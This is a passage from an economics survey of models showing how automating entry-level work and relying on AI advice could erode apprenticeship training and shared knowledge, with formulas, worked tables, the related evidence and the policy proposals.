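In the 2025 version of the model, an economy's stock of tacit knowledge is multiplied each generation by (L + ν)^θ. L is the amount of routine work beginners do for each expert, ν is the contribution of new ideas, and θ reflects how widely skill varies among experts. When the best experts work with more beginners, their methods spread further.

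The table applies this to Ide's illustrative numbers, in which θ is 0.5, new ideas contribute nothing, and each expert needs three units of routine work. Supervising beginners becomes more expensive with each extra task, so experts give them tasks only until a machine would be cheaper.

| Cost of a machine per task | Long-run outcome | Work by beginners per expert | Change in tacit knowledge per generation |
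|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Full learning | 3 | +73% |
| 1.2 | Constrained learning | 1.2 | +10% |
| 1.05 | Constrained learning | 1.05 | +2% |
| 0.75 | Learning breakdown | 0.75 at first | −13% at first |

In *full learning*, machines are so expensive that beginners do all the routine work. In *constrained learning*, machines do some of it, but beginners still have enough contact with experts for knowledge to keep growing. In *learning breakdown*, each generation knows less than the one before, and output falls towards the level that a minimum of skill can produce. Learning can also break down because experts know too little at the start, which gives beginners little reason to learn from them.

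Cheaper machines immediately raise experts' incomes in all three cases. In the first two, incomes later fall below what they would have been without the cheaper machines, and the loss to later generations can outweigh the early gain. After a breakdown, making machines even cheaper is purely beneficial because almost no tacit knowledge is left to lose.

AI that makes beginners easier to supervise increases learning instead. If it cut the cost of supervision by 15% in the row where a machine costs 1.2, experts would give beginners about 1.4 units of work, and knowledge would grow by 19% per generation instead of 10%. Output would rise immediately and in the long run. Ide therefore thinks estimates of AI's benefits should distinguish between replacing beginners and helping them.

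### The cost in growth

To judge how much automation might cost, Ide uses this formula:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Δg is the reduction in annual growth in percentage points, g is growth before AI, and a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over. x is the share of growth that comes from people passing on knowledge, and new ideas account for the rest. θ has the same meaning as before, and T is the length of each half of a career in years.

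With the values in Ide's main estimates (g = 0.02, x = 0.65, θ = 0.5 and T = 20), annual growth is about 0.35 percentage points lower if AI takes over 30% of entry-level tasks, and about 0.05 points lower if it takes over 5%. In the 30% case, x^(1/θ) is 0.65², or 0.4225, and multiplying by 0.30 gives 0.127. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.873, and raising that to the power θ/T, which is 0.025, gives 0.9966. The loss is 102 × (1 − 0.9966), or about 0.35 points.

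Ide weighs this against a one-off gain in productivity when firms adopt AI, which happens in 2035 in the model. The gains of 0.7% and 7% come from forecasts that other economists published in 2024. The last row of the table extends the same formulas to the automation of all entry-level tasks.

| Entry-level tasks automated | One-off gain | Annual growth afterwards | Output in 2100 (without AI in 2035 = 100) | Compared with no AI |
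|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00% | 362 | – |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.95% | 352 | −3% |
| 30% | 7% | 1.65% | 311 | −14% |
| 100% | 25% | 0.61% | 186 | −49% |

With 30% of tasks automated, output is higher until about 2055 than it would have been without AI. After that it is lower, by 14% in 2100, but it still triples over the 65 years.

This is close to weak decoupling, except that experts' average skill keeps growing in this calculation, though by 2100 it is about a fifth lower than it would have been without AI. Skill falls and growth stops only in a learning breakdown.

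With Ide's main numbers, new ideas alone would keep output growing by 0.6% a year even if no entry-level work were left for people. But if passing on knowledge accounted for 80% of growth instead of 65%, automating about 85% of entry-level tasks would be enough to stop growth.

The result therefore depends heavily on x, for which the evidence is thin, and also on θ. Ide takes the midpoint of two estimates of how much growth in rich countries comes from ideas that spread between countries, 32.5%, and doubles it to 65% by assuming that ideas spreading within a country matter just as much. With 30% of tasks automated, the loss ranges from 0.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year across the combinations of x and θ that Ide tried.

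Ide calls the estimates a "worst-case scenario", mainly because they leave out most of the ways AI could help. They include only a one-time productivity gain from AI, but a further gain of 7% every 20 years would cancel the loss. They also leave out the possibility that AI could help people have new ideas. On the other hand, the assumption that AI automates at most 30% of entry-level tasks comes from forecasts that predate much of AI's recent progress.

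The disruption might also be temporary. If beginners lost 30% of their tasks for 20 years and new junior jobs then replaced the old ones, growth would recover and output would end up almost exactly where it would have been without AI. Firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of senior staff, which could bring junior jobs back. Friebel and colleagues, whose work Ide cites, model this cycle of hiring freezes and recovery.

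In the payroll sample, the two most exposed groups of occupations provided 57% of jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022. If AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, and every missing job was a lost chance to learn, beginners have lost about 11% of their training (0.57 × 0.19). By Ide's formula, a lasting loss of that size would lower annual growth by roughly 0.12 percentage points. The gap in the national survey was only a sixth as large, which would imply a reduction of about 0.02 points. Either effect would so far be too small and too recent to see in output.

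### Beginners who learn from weaker experts

In a June 2026 revision, Ide shows that growth can slow even if every beginner still finds a job. The revised model is mainly about whom beginners learn from.

Suppose there are 200 experts of varying skill and 200 beginners. Each expert needs two beginners, so the best 100 experts train all the beginners and the other 100 have none. AI then takes over a fifth of the beginners' work, so each expert needs only 1.6. The best 100 now employ 160 beginners, and the remaining 40 go to the next 25 experts, who could not get staff before. Output rises because AI does its share of the work better than beginners did and more experts are producing. But 40 beginners now learn from weaker experts, and will later pass on what they learned.

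In this version, each generation's output grows by a factor equal to the number of beginners per expert, raised to the power θ. With θ at 0.5 and 20 years per generation, reducing the number of beginners per expert from 2 to 1.6 lowers growth from about 1.7% a year to 1.2%. The loss is larger than in the earlier calculation, partly because this version doesn't include growth from new ideas.

Counts of entry-level jobs would not show this damage. Ide mentions reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but no study has yet followed beginners displaced by AI to their next employer. There is better evidence that experienced colleagues help beginners learn. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of one large American company, where young software engineers who sat near experienced coworkers received more feedback and later wrote better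 code.

AI could also help by saving experts' time. A senior lawyer who needs half as long to supervise each case, and so takes on twice as many, may train more beginners in total even though each case needs fewer. Growth would then speed up. Technology that creates new tasks for beginners has the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but admits this may be because the AI studied saved little time.

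### Cheap technology with two possible outcomes

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) gives new tasks a larger role. In the model, people learn by doing tasks and learn faster when firms leave more tasks to people. Once they are skilled enough, they become managers, who develop new products and kinds of work. The same technology can both replace workers in existing tasks and help managers create new ones.

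When on-the-job learning is strong enough, such an economy can settle into either of two lasting states. In the high-learning state, many skilled managers create plenty of new tasks, from which the next generation learns. Workers' wages are low, which gives firms less reason to automate. In the low-learning state, firms automate most entry-level work, few people become skilled managers, and there are few new tasks to learn from. At the extreme, machines do all entry-level tasks and nobody learns on the job.

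When the technology gets cheaper, it helps managers in the high-learning state create more tasks, which speeds up learning and produces better managers. In the low-learning state, it leads firms to automate the remaining tasks and can push the economy into what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Output and workers' lifetime welfare are higher in the high-learning state, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms in the trap would have little reason to change course.

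If learning on the job matters less, only one outcome is possible, and cheap enough technology leads to full automation. The paper does not estimate which case fits the United States or any other economy. The payroll data also give little help in deciding. Workers in the model earn more in the low-learning state, but in the data base pay has grown at similar rates across levels of exposure to AI.

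Some experimental evidence, such as Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, supports the assumption that people learn by doing tasks. It is less certain that skilled managers will create new tasks for beginners, because managers who use AI to develop a new product may also use it to do the routine work that the product creates.

### When an apprenticeship survives

Garicano and Rayo (2025) consider one expert training one beginner. AI lets an untrained person produce more, so training adds less. It also makes experts more productive, so training leads to a better job. The apprenticeship survives if their combined benefit exceeds the cost of taking the beginner on.

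Suppose an untrained person produces €40,000 a year, an expert produces €100,000, and training is worth its cost if it adds at least €30,000 a year. Training adds €60,000, so it goes ahead. If AI raises the untrained person's output to €80,000 but leaves the expert's unchanged, training adds only €20,000, so it stops. If AI also raises the expert's output to €130,000, training adds €50,000 and is worthwhile again.

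On this view, the value of training depends on whether AI helps experts more than it helps untrained people. At the software company with the AI assistant, the weakest support agents gained the most and the best gained nothing, which would make training less worthwhile. In jobs that require more judgement, AI may help experts more. This can also change over time, as AI that first helped with simple tasks takes on harder ones.

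### Taxes and subsidies to protect training

The three models imply different policies because they differ on where the problem lies. In Garicano and Rayo's model, as Afrouzi and colleagues describe it, an apprenticeship ends only when it is no longer worthwhile for the two people involved, and its end harms nobody else. A government would then have little reason to save it.

Beginners in Ide's model cannot pay for their training, so they lose it even though it is worth more than it costs. Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring, apprenticeships and training, and taxes or rules to discourage excessive automation of entry-level work. In the earlier example, where hiring a beginner cost €10,000 more than using AI, a subsidy slightly above €10,000 would make the beginner cheaper to hire. A tax of the same size on the AI would also work, but it would raise costs for firms whose routine work doesn't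 train anyone.

A subsidy for every entry-level job might also fail. If Ide's 2026 model is right, what matters is whether beginners work with the best experts, and the subsidy could help weaker firms attract beginners away from those experts.

Afrouzi and colleagues see a problem that would remain even if beginners could pay for their training. How fast people learn depends on how many tasks all firms together leave to them. One worker can't change that by accepting a lower wage, and a firm that keeps its junior tasks mostly trains people for other employers. They propose taxing profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on creating new ones at the same percentage rate. A general tax on AI could do harm because it would make new tasks more expensive too.

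A tax office would struggle to separate the two uses, since a firm may use one AI subscription for both. It would also have to know the right tax rate. In the model, the rate depends on how far the value of skill to society exceeds its value to the person or firm paying for it, and should be highest when the economy is close to the trap. Nobody has measured this for AI. A training subsidy is easier to administer, and a government that overestimated the problem would still get better-trained workers.

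### AI as a source of tacit knowledge

Training matters less if AI can supply the missing experience. Autor and Thompson argue that a model can acquire tacit knowledge by learning from examples. Unlike an expert, it can help millions of people at once. An accountant who never had a good teacher could ask an AI what an experienced colleague would do.

Ide examines this in an extension of the 2025 model, in which an expert can pay for an AI system with a fixed level of skill and then work at that level. Only experts who are worse than the AI, after allowing for its cost, will use it. This makes a breakdown less harmful because output settles at the level of the AI instead of the lowest level of human skill. In Ide's illustrative numbers, this more than triples the minimum output.

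But the AI also makes a breakdown more likely. Beginners who expect to have an AI later gain less from learning now, so fewer of them will work hard for little pay to learn what an expert knows. Some economies that would have kept growing through human learning then stagnate. When firms automate entry-level work, there are fewer places for beginners, and AI advice makes beginners less willing to take them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe a related danger for knowledge shared by a whole society.

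This result depends on the assumption that beginners learn nothing from the AI's advice. An expert who relies on it can only teach them to ask the AI. If people could follow the AI's reasoning, beginners would absorb its knowledge as they worked, and the harm would disappear. Ide therefore recommends support for AI that can explain its reasoning, though companies that sell AI may prefer customers who keep needing it. The support agents' faster work during outages suggests that people can learn from AI's advice even without an explanation, at least in a job where they soon see whether it worked.

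Ide also assumed that AI could advise experts but could not do their whole job, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now. If AI's skill keeps rising, even an economy with excellent experts may eventually stop training beginners through hands-on work. Growth would then depend on how fast AI improves. If AI improves faster than people would have, Ide accepts that it is the better source of growth. The danger is that AI overtakes human experts and then stops improving. Output would stop growing too, and the economy could not easily return to hands-on training, because few people would still know the work well enough to teach it.

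## Shared knowledge: a model in which good AI advice ends human learning

Beginners learn much of their trade from experienced colleagues, but everyone also relies on knowledge shared across society, such as how a disease spreads or what a government bond is. People add to this knowledge largely as a by-product of working on their own problems. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI works on those problems for them. In the model, accurate advice improves decisions at first, but it can eventually destroy the shared knowledge that makes the advice useful.

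### What an investor needs to know

Someone investing their savings needs general knowledge about how shares and bonds work, how markets have behaved and what could go wrong in the economy. They also need to know their own situation, including when they will need the money and how large a loss they could bear. Knowing that they cannot afford a big loss helps little unless they also know which investments are risky.

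People who study the subject learn both things at once. A little of what they learn reaches others, for instance when they answer a question on a public forum. Nobody pays them for this, so they study only as much as their own decision requires.

In the model, AI advises people on their own situation, for example by recommending a portfolio based on an investor's income and plans. The basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which textbooks and websites already made available.

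### Less study, less shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. In slightly simplified notation, a person's knowledge of their own situation is:

Y = p + m·e + A

Here p is what they know without studying, e is their effort, m is how much they learn from each unit of effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. If X is the stock of general knowledge, then:

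chance of a good decision = G(X) × G(Y)

G converts precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough. It rises from zero towards one, more and more slowly. Because the two terms are multiplied, perfect advice is worthless when X is zero. (The full model lets general knowledge have some value on its own, but not advice.)

People study until a little more effort would cost them more than it gains:

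e = [m · G(X) · g(Y)]^ε

The term g(Y) is the benefit of slightly more precision, which shrinks as Y grows. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1%. Better advice raises Y, which lowers the reward for studying, so people study less. An increase in general knowledge leads them to study more.

The next group of people, or cohort, inherits a stock X′:

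1/X′ = 1/(X + k·e) + d

In the model, k measures how much people's effort adds to the stock of shared knowledge, and it is higher when more people share what they learn. The rate at which knowledge goes out of date, for example when banks invent new financial products, is d. If d is 0.25 and nobody studies, a stock of 2 falls to 1.33 for the next cohort. A smaller stock makes studying less rewarding, which reduces effort further.

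### When the stock dies out

The stock is certain to die out if ε is above four and the advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. The cutoff is four because, when an already small stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the effort, while the reward for studying falls to about 71% of what it was. That lower reward cuts effort by half if ε is two, which leaves more than enough to maintain the stock, but if ε is six, effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking.

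When ε is above four but advice is less accurate, the outcome depends on how much knowledge a society starts with. Knowledge settles at a healthy level if it starts above a tipping point and disappears if it starts below. More accurate advice raises the tipping point.

If the elasticity ε is below four, there is no such trap, so the stock cannot collapse suddenly. It still declines gradually as advice improves, and goes to zero as advice approaches perfection.

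Nobody has measured ε for learning. A value of four would mean a strong reaction, with a 10% smaller reward cutting effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect ε to vary between fields. Doctors and lawyers have to keep studying because of licences, liability and reputation. Private investors have no such obligations, so collapse is more plausible in private investing than in medicine.

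### Better decisions first, worse ones later

The table applies these equations to made-up numbers, with ε at 5, m at 5, k at 50, p at 0.5 and d at 0.25. With these values, people learn about as much about their own situation from advice with an accuracy of 1 as they used to learn by studying. Welfare is the chance of a good decision minus the disutility of effort.

| Accuracy of advice | Good decisions in the first cohort | Good decisions in the long run | Shared stock in the long run | Welfare in the long run |
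|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 71% | 71% | 3.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 71% | 2.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 75% | 69% | 2.11 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 78% | 59% | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 1.6 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The threshold for collapse is an accuracy of just under 1.5. At 1.6, people make good decisions 79% of the time in the first cohort, 72% in the second and 67% in the third, and the share then falls towards zero.

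Welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to about 0.9 and then falls. Advice helps people a lot when they know little about their own situation, but each further improvement in the advice helps less. Meanwhile, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and each further loss does more harm because less is left.

The first two columns of percentages matter most for output. The first cohort does better with AI in every row, and it gains most in the row that ends in collapse. A large early rise in productivity would therefore be no evidence that the gain will last. The model does not specify whether a cohort lasts a year or a generation, so economists cannot use it to work out how long to wait before judging.

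Output and welfare can also move in opposite directions. With an accuracy of 1, people eventually make slightly worse decisions than they did without AI, but they are better off because they study much less. GDP would reflect the worse decisions but not the extra free time. The model leaves out machinery, hours of work and technical progress, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on GDP.

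### Blurring the advice

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random errors to it. If general knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, regulators would first ban AI advice temporarily, to make people study until general knowledge is back above that point. They would then permanently cap accuracy at the level that is best for welfare. The ban is unnecessary if general knowledge is still above the tipping point, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is less accurate than the cap allows.

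This policy is best only if policies are judged by average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to the people who live through the ban. In medicine, a cap would also mean deliberately giving patients worse advice to benefit later ones. Kallel and El Louadi think that no company would willingly make its product worse and that countries would struggle to agree on a cap.

They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better. This raises k in the equations and always increases welfare, but the returns diminish sharply. In a very large community, doubling the accuracy of AI advice that shared knowledge can withstand would require roughly squaring the number of people who share.

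The economist Thiemo Fetzer accepts the mechanism in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*. He argues that markets reward private predictions but neglect the checking of shared knowledge, and he proposes public institutions that reward this checking. AI could do some of the pooling of knowledge itself, but a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, warns against relying on one system for everything. An AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds them back too quickly cannot reliably improve learning, whereas systems trained on a particular topic or community can.

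### Fewer easy questions on Stack Overflow

The model's first prediction is that people who get answers from AI contribute less in public. The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, reported that activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

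A fall in activity overstates the loss of knowledge if the missing questions already had answers. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI to grade a sample of questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, where the site already had plenty of material.

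These are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of hard questions may also have fallen. It did if the total fell by more than about 72% (1 − 15/54). Beginners' questions could also matter later, because people who never start using the site are unlikely to become its experts.

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, shows no such decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice forums, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby forums. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by an estimated 5% relative to the hobby forums, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. There were too few AI-written posts to hide a decline as large as earlier research had reported.

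Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of forum were already growing at different rates. The 25% fall on Stack Overflow could also partly reflect problems specific to that site. However, their main comparison ends in May 2023, when AI was much less capable and far fewer people used it.

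Even a real fall in public questions would not prove that shared knowledge is shrinking. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people may be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents. AI companies may then learn from conversations that other people cannot read. Knowledge would still accumulate, but access to it would depend on the companies.

### Older experts

In the basic model, everyone is alike, lives for one period and studies only for their own benefit. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older people who pass on what they know. A retired doctor who writes a textbook is not trying to solve a problem of her own, so good AI advice gives her no reason to stop.

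Such people add a steady inflow, s, to the shared stock:

1/X′ = 1/(X + k·e + s) + d

Acemoglu and colleagues analyse the same equation in an extension of their model, though for knowledge produced by machines. If s is positive, the stock can no longer fall to zero. Robbins is therefore right that a small group of committed experts would change the result. In the table's worst case, with an accuracy of 1.6, if s equals a tenth of what people contributed before AI, the long-run share of good decisions is 70% instead of zero. If s equals a fifth, the share is 73%, which is better than without AI.

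Some evidence suggests that experts do keep contributing. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research which found that newer users accounted for most of the site's decline, while experienced ones stayed active. But today's experts built their knowledge before AI could do the work for them. If young people study less, they will have less to pass on when they are old, and s will eventually shrink.

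### Proofs produced by machines

Machines could supply the inflow of general knowledge instead. Kallel and El Louadi criticise the model for assuming that AI cannot produce such knowledge. The basic version does assume this, but the extension allows AI to produce it in fields where a computer can check the results. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. Evidence from mathematics in 2026 is even stronger.

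In April, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, according to a timeline by Lean, the organisation behind a programming language in which computers can check proofs. Ramsey numbers describe how large a network must be before certain patterns have to appear in it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

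On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code states the right theorem, and several independent programs had checked every step.

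Checking has also become much faster. OpenAI took 17 hours to put its 166-page proof into a form that a computer can check. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed about 130,000 hours.

These results show that human study is no longer the only source of new general knowledge, but not that people have become unnecessary to producing it. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work guided by an expert, while most of the October results apparently needed little guidance.

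It is also unclear how much people learn from a proof they cannot read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write out the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can safely use the theorem, but they may need years to extract the ideas behind it. This delay matters less for output if machines can apply those ideas themselves.

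### When machines add to the stock

The model's conclusion changes if machines add enough to shared knowledge. If AI advice had an accuracy of 1.6 and machines added as much as people did before AI, the share of good decisions would stay at the first cohort's 79%. If the advice were perfect but machines added only a tenth as much, people would stop studying altogether, and the long-run share would still be 79%, compared with 71% before AI. Human learning would then end without reducing output, which is strong decoupling.

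Acemoglu and colleagues are more cautious. In their extension, more accurate advice still reduces the shared stock of knowledge, because people study less while the machines' contribution stays the same. In practice, the same progress in AI is likely to improve both the advice and the discoveries, so Kallel and El Louadi let the machines' contribution grow with accuracy. The stock can then rise even as people study less. AI can also let people add more to the stock with the same effort, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

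The answer will probably differ between fields. A computer can check a proof within hours, but no program can confirm today that an investment strategy will work over the next twenty years. Models that learn from their own unchecked answers can get worse. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, show that this decline could leave people worse off than they were before AI.

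Even so, the case for collapse is weaker for investors than it first appears. Companies publish accounts and markets produce prices whether or not private investors study them, and an AI can read both. It could learn about a new financial product from the issuer's documents without anyone discussing it on a forum. Learning how the product performs in a crisis would take longer, but human investors would have to wait for that too.

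Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. A decline would be strong evidence that shared knowledge is decaying, but this tests their version of the model, in which AI depends on that knowledge for its accuracy. In the basic version by Acemoglu and colleagues, the advice stays just as accurate, and decisions get worse only because people have lost the general knowledge needed to use it. Researchers would therefore also have to measure how well people's decisions turn out, which can take years for investments or medical treatment.

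## An economy in which machines can do all essential work

In the models of training and shared knowledge, people still do work that machines cannot fully take over, such as teaching beginners or adding to what society knows. The case that output can keep rising while skills decline is strongest if no such work exists. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy without such work. Its output eventually depends almost entirely on computing power, and a loss of human skill barely affects it.

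### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the know-how to do every kind of valuable work with computers and the machines they control. He also assumes that computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. AGI makes it possible to automate every task, but doing so may not be worthwhile, because compute is finite at any moment and has other uses.

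Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless it does more of them or their price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, scientific research and keeping public order. Other work is *supplementary* ("accessory" in Restrepo's earlier draft), meaning that output can grow indefinitely while the amount of this work stays the same. Crafts, hospitality, customer support and even judging may be supplementary, though much depends on what people will want in future.

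Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. This happens even though the theory of trade might suggest that people could keep a few essential tasks, just as countries gain by specialising in what they do relatively well. If machines produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries, energy would become ever more plentiful as compute grew, while the number of deliveries stayed the same. Eventually another computer would be worth more making deliveries than producing energy, so firms would automate deliveries too.

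### Output, wages and the value of skill

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = a × (Q + C)

Q is the amount of compute, C is the amount needed to replace everything people do, and a is the output from one unit of compute. Supplementary work would add another term, also limited by the compute needed to automate that work. In the growth-accounting equation, skill multiplies the other inputs, but here human work is only added to the work of machines. The table uses a = 1 and C = 100.

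| Compute | Output | Labour's share of income | Output if people lose half their skill | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 150 | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10% | 950 | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% | 9,950 | 0.5% |

The loss is 50 units in every row. A decline in skill therefore always reduces output, whereas under strong decoupling it would not. But as output grows, the loss becomes a negligible share of it.

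Wages stay positive because employing a worker saves compute. Suppose one unit of compute produces €1,000 a year and a machine would need 50 units to do an engineer's job. Employing the engineer frees those 50 units for other work, so her work is worth €50,000 a year. If the economy acquires ten times as much compute, each unit still produces €1,000, so her wage stays the same. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because other income grows, even if no wage falls. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them, since firms would otherwise automate their work.

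Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce what they used to produce without AGI. In an efficient economy, they would withdraw only if their work were worth less in the wider economy, so the work of those who stay must be worth at least as much as before. The argument fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, because the group would have to compete with machines for them. Some workers could also suffer large losses even if total wages rose.

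A skill's value to an individual comes to depend on how much compute it saves. Arithmetic takes so little compute that being able to do it is worth almost nothing, and the same could become true of reading and writing. A skill can be worth most shortly before it loses its value. As machines take over some of the tasks it is used for, people move to the remaining ones, which may pay very well. Once machines can do the last of these, pay drops to the cost of the compute. If a lack of know-how is holding automation back, that drop comes suddenly, and a student could spend years learning a skill that no longer earns extra pay by graduation.

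In an extension of the model, machines do research as well. Output then grows faster than compute:

growth of Y = growth of Q × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, output grows by 15%. The supply of ideas would depend on compute rather than on people's skills, which would answer the objection that a less skilled population has fewer ideas.

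By Restrepo's figures, such an economy may be some way off. In 2023, the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all those computers together matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace, reaching this level would take another 26 to 37 years. However, the comparison is crude. AI needs far less calculation than a brain for many tasks, so machines could overtake people's contribution much sooner.

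### When one task still needs people

The result changes completely if machines can do every essential task except one. Consider an economy with two tasks:

Y = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

M is how much machines produce in their task, and H is how much people produce in theirs. The number of workers is fixed, so H falls only if workers become less skilled.

| M | H | Output | Output if H had stayed at 1 | Loss of output from a further 1% fall in skill |
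|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 1.82 | 0.92% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 1.59 | 1.98 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00% |

Output first rises as skill falls, which is weak decoupling, but it can never exceed 2H, however good the machines become. Once output nears that limit, it falls along with skill. In the last row it is back at its starting level, even though machines are a thousand times more productive. The last column moves in the opposite direction from strong decoupling because better machines make the one remaining human skill more important.

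The limit disappears if machines can do the human task too. Suppose that in the third row machines add 10 units to the 0.8 that people produce. Output rises from 1.59 to 19.5, and it would still be 18.2 if people then lost the skill altogether. So the same decline in skill can be ruinous or almost harmless, depending on whether machines can do the human task at all.

### Weak links in American growth

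Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*, and treat every task in the economy as one. How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 0.5 in the two-task example. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so their tasks are even poorer substitutes. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by:

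(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives 2, the ceiling in the example when H is 1. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely good programming would raise GDP by about 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti assume that mental work of the kind a remote worker can do accounts for a third of GDP. With σ still at 0.3, doing all of it infinitely well would raise GDP by only 18%. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and GDP would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

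The history of computers suggests that they do not easily replace other inputs to production. The share of American business income going to owners of computers and related equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a rising share of their income on them.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in American business and judge when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023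 would not have happened.

People's improvement at their own tasks and every other source of productivity growth together contributed about nothing, leaving out the gains from longer schooling, which statisticians count separately. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than a graduate of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer. If so, Americans grew richer for seventy years mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which gives some support to the idea that output can rise without rising skill.

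These numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, stopping automation would eliminate 57% of productivity growth. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the evidence that machines improved faster than people almost disappears.

### If a few tasks stay human

If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise to 3.6 times its earlier level with σ at 0.3. After that, output per worker would grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume people improve by 0.5% a year. If people instead became 0.5% worse each year, output per worker would eventually shrink at that rate.

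Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. None of these depends mainly on literacy, though an electrician has to read plans and a negotiator has to read contracts. A population could lose much of its ability to write reports and still be good at this work. In Restrepo's account, it also matters whether each task is essential. Professional sport, another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, could stay human forever without holding back the rest of the economy.

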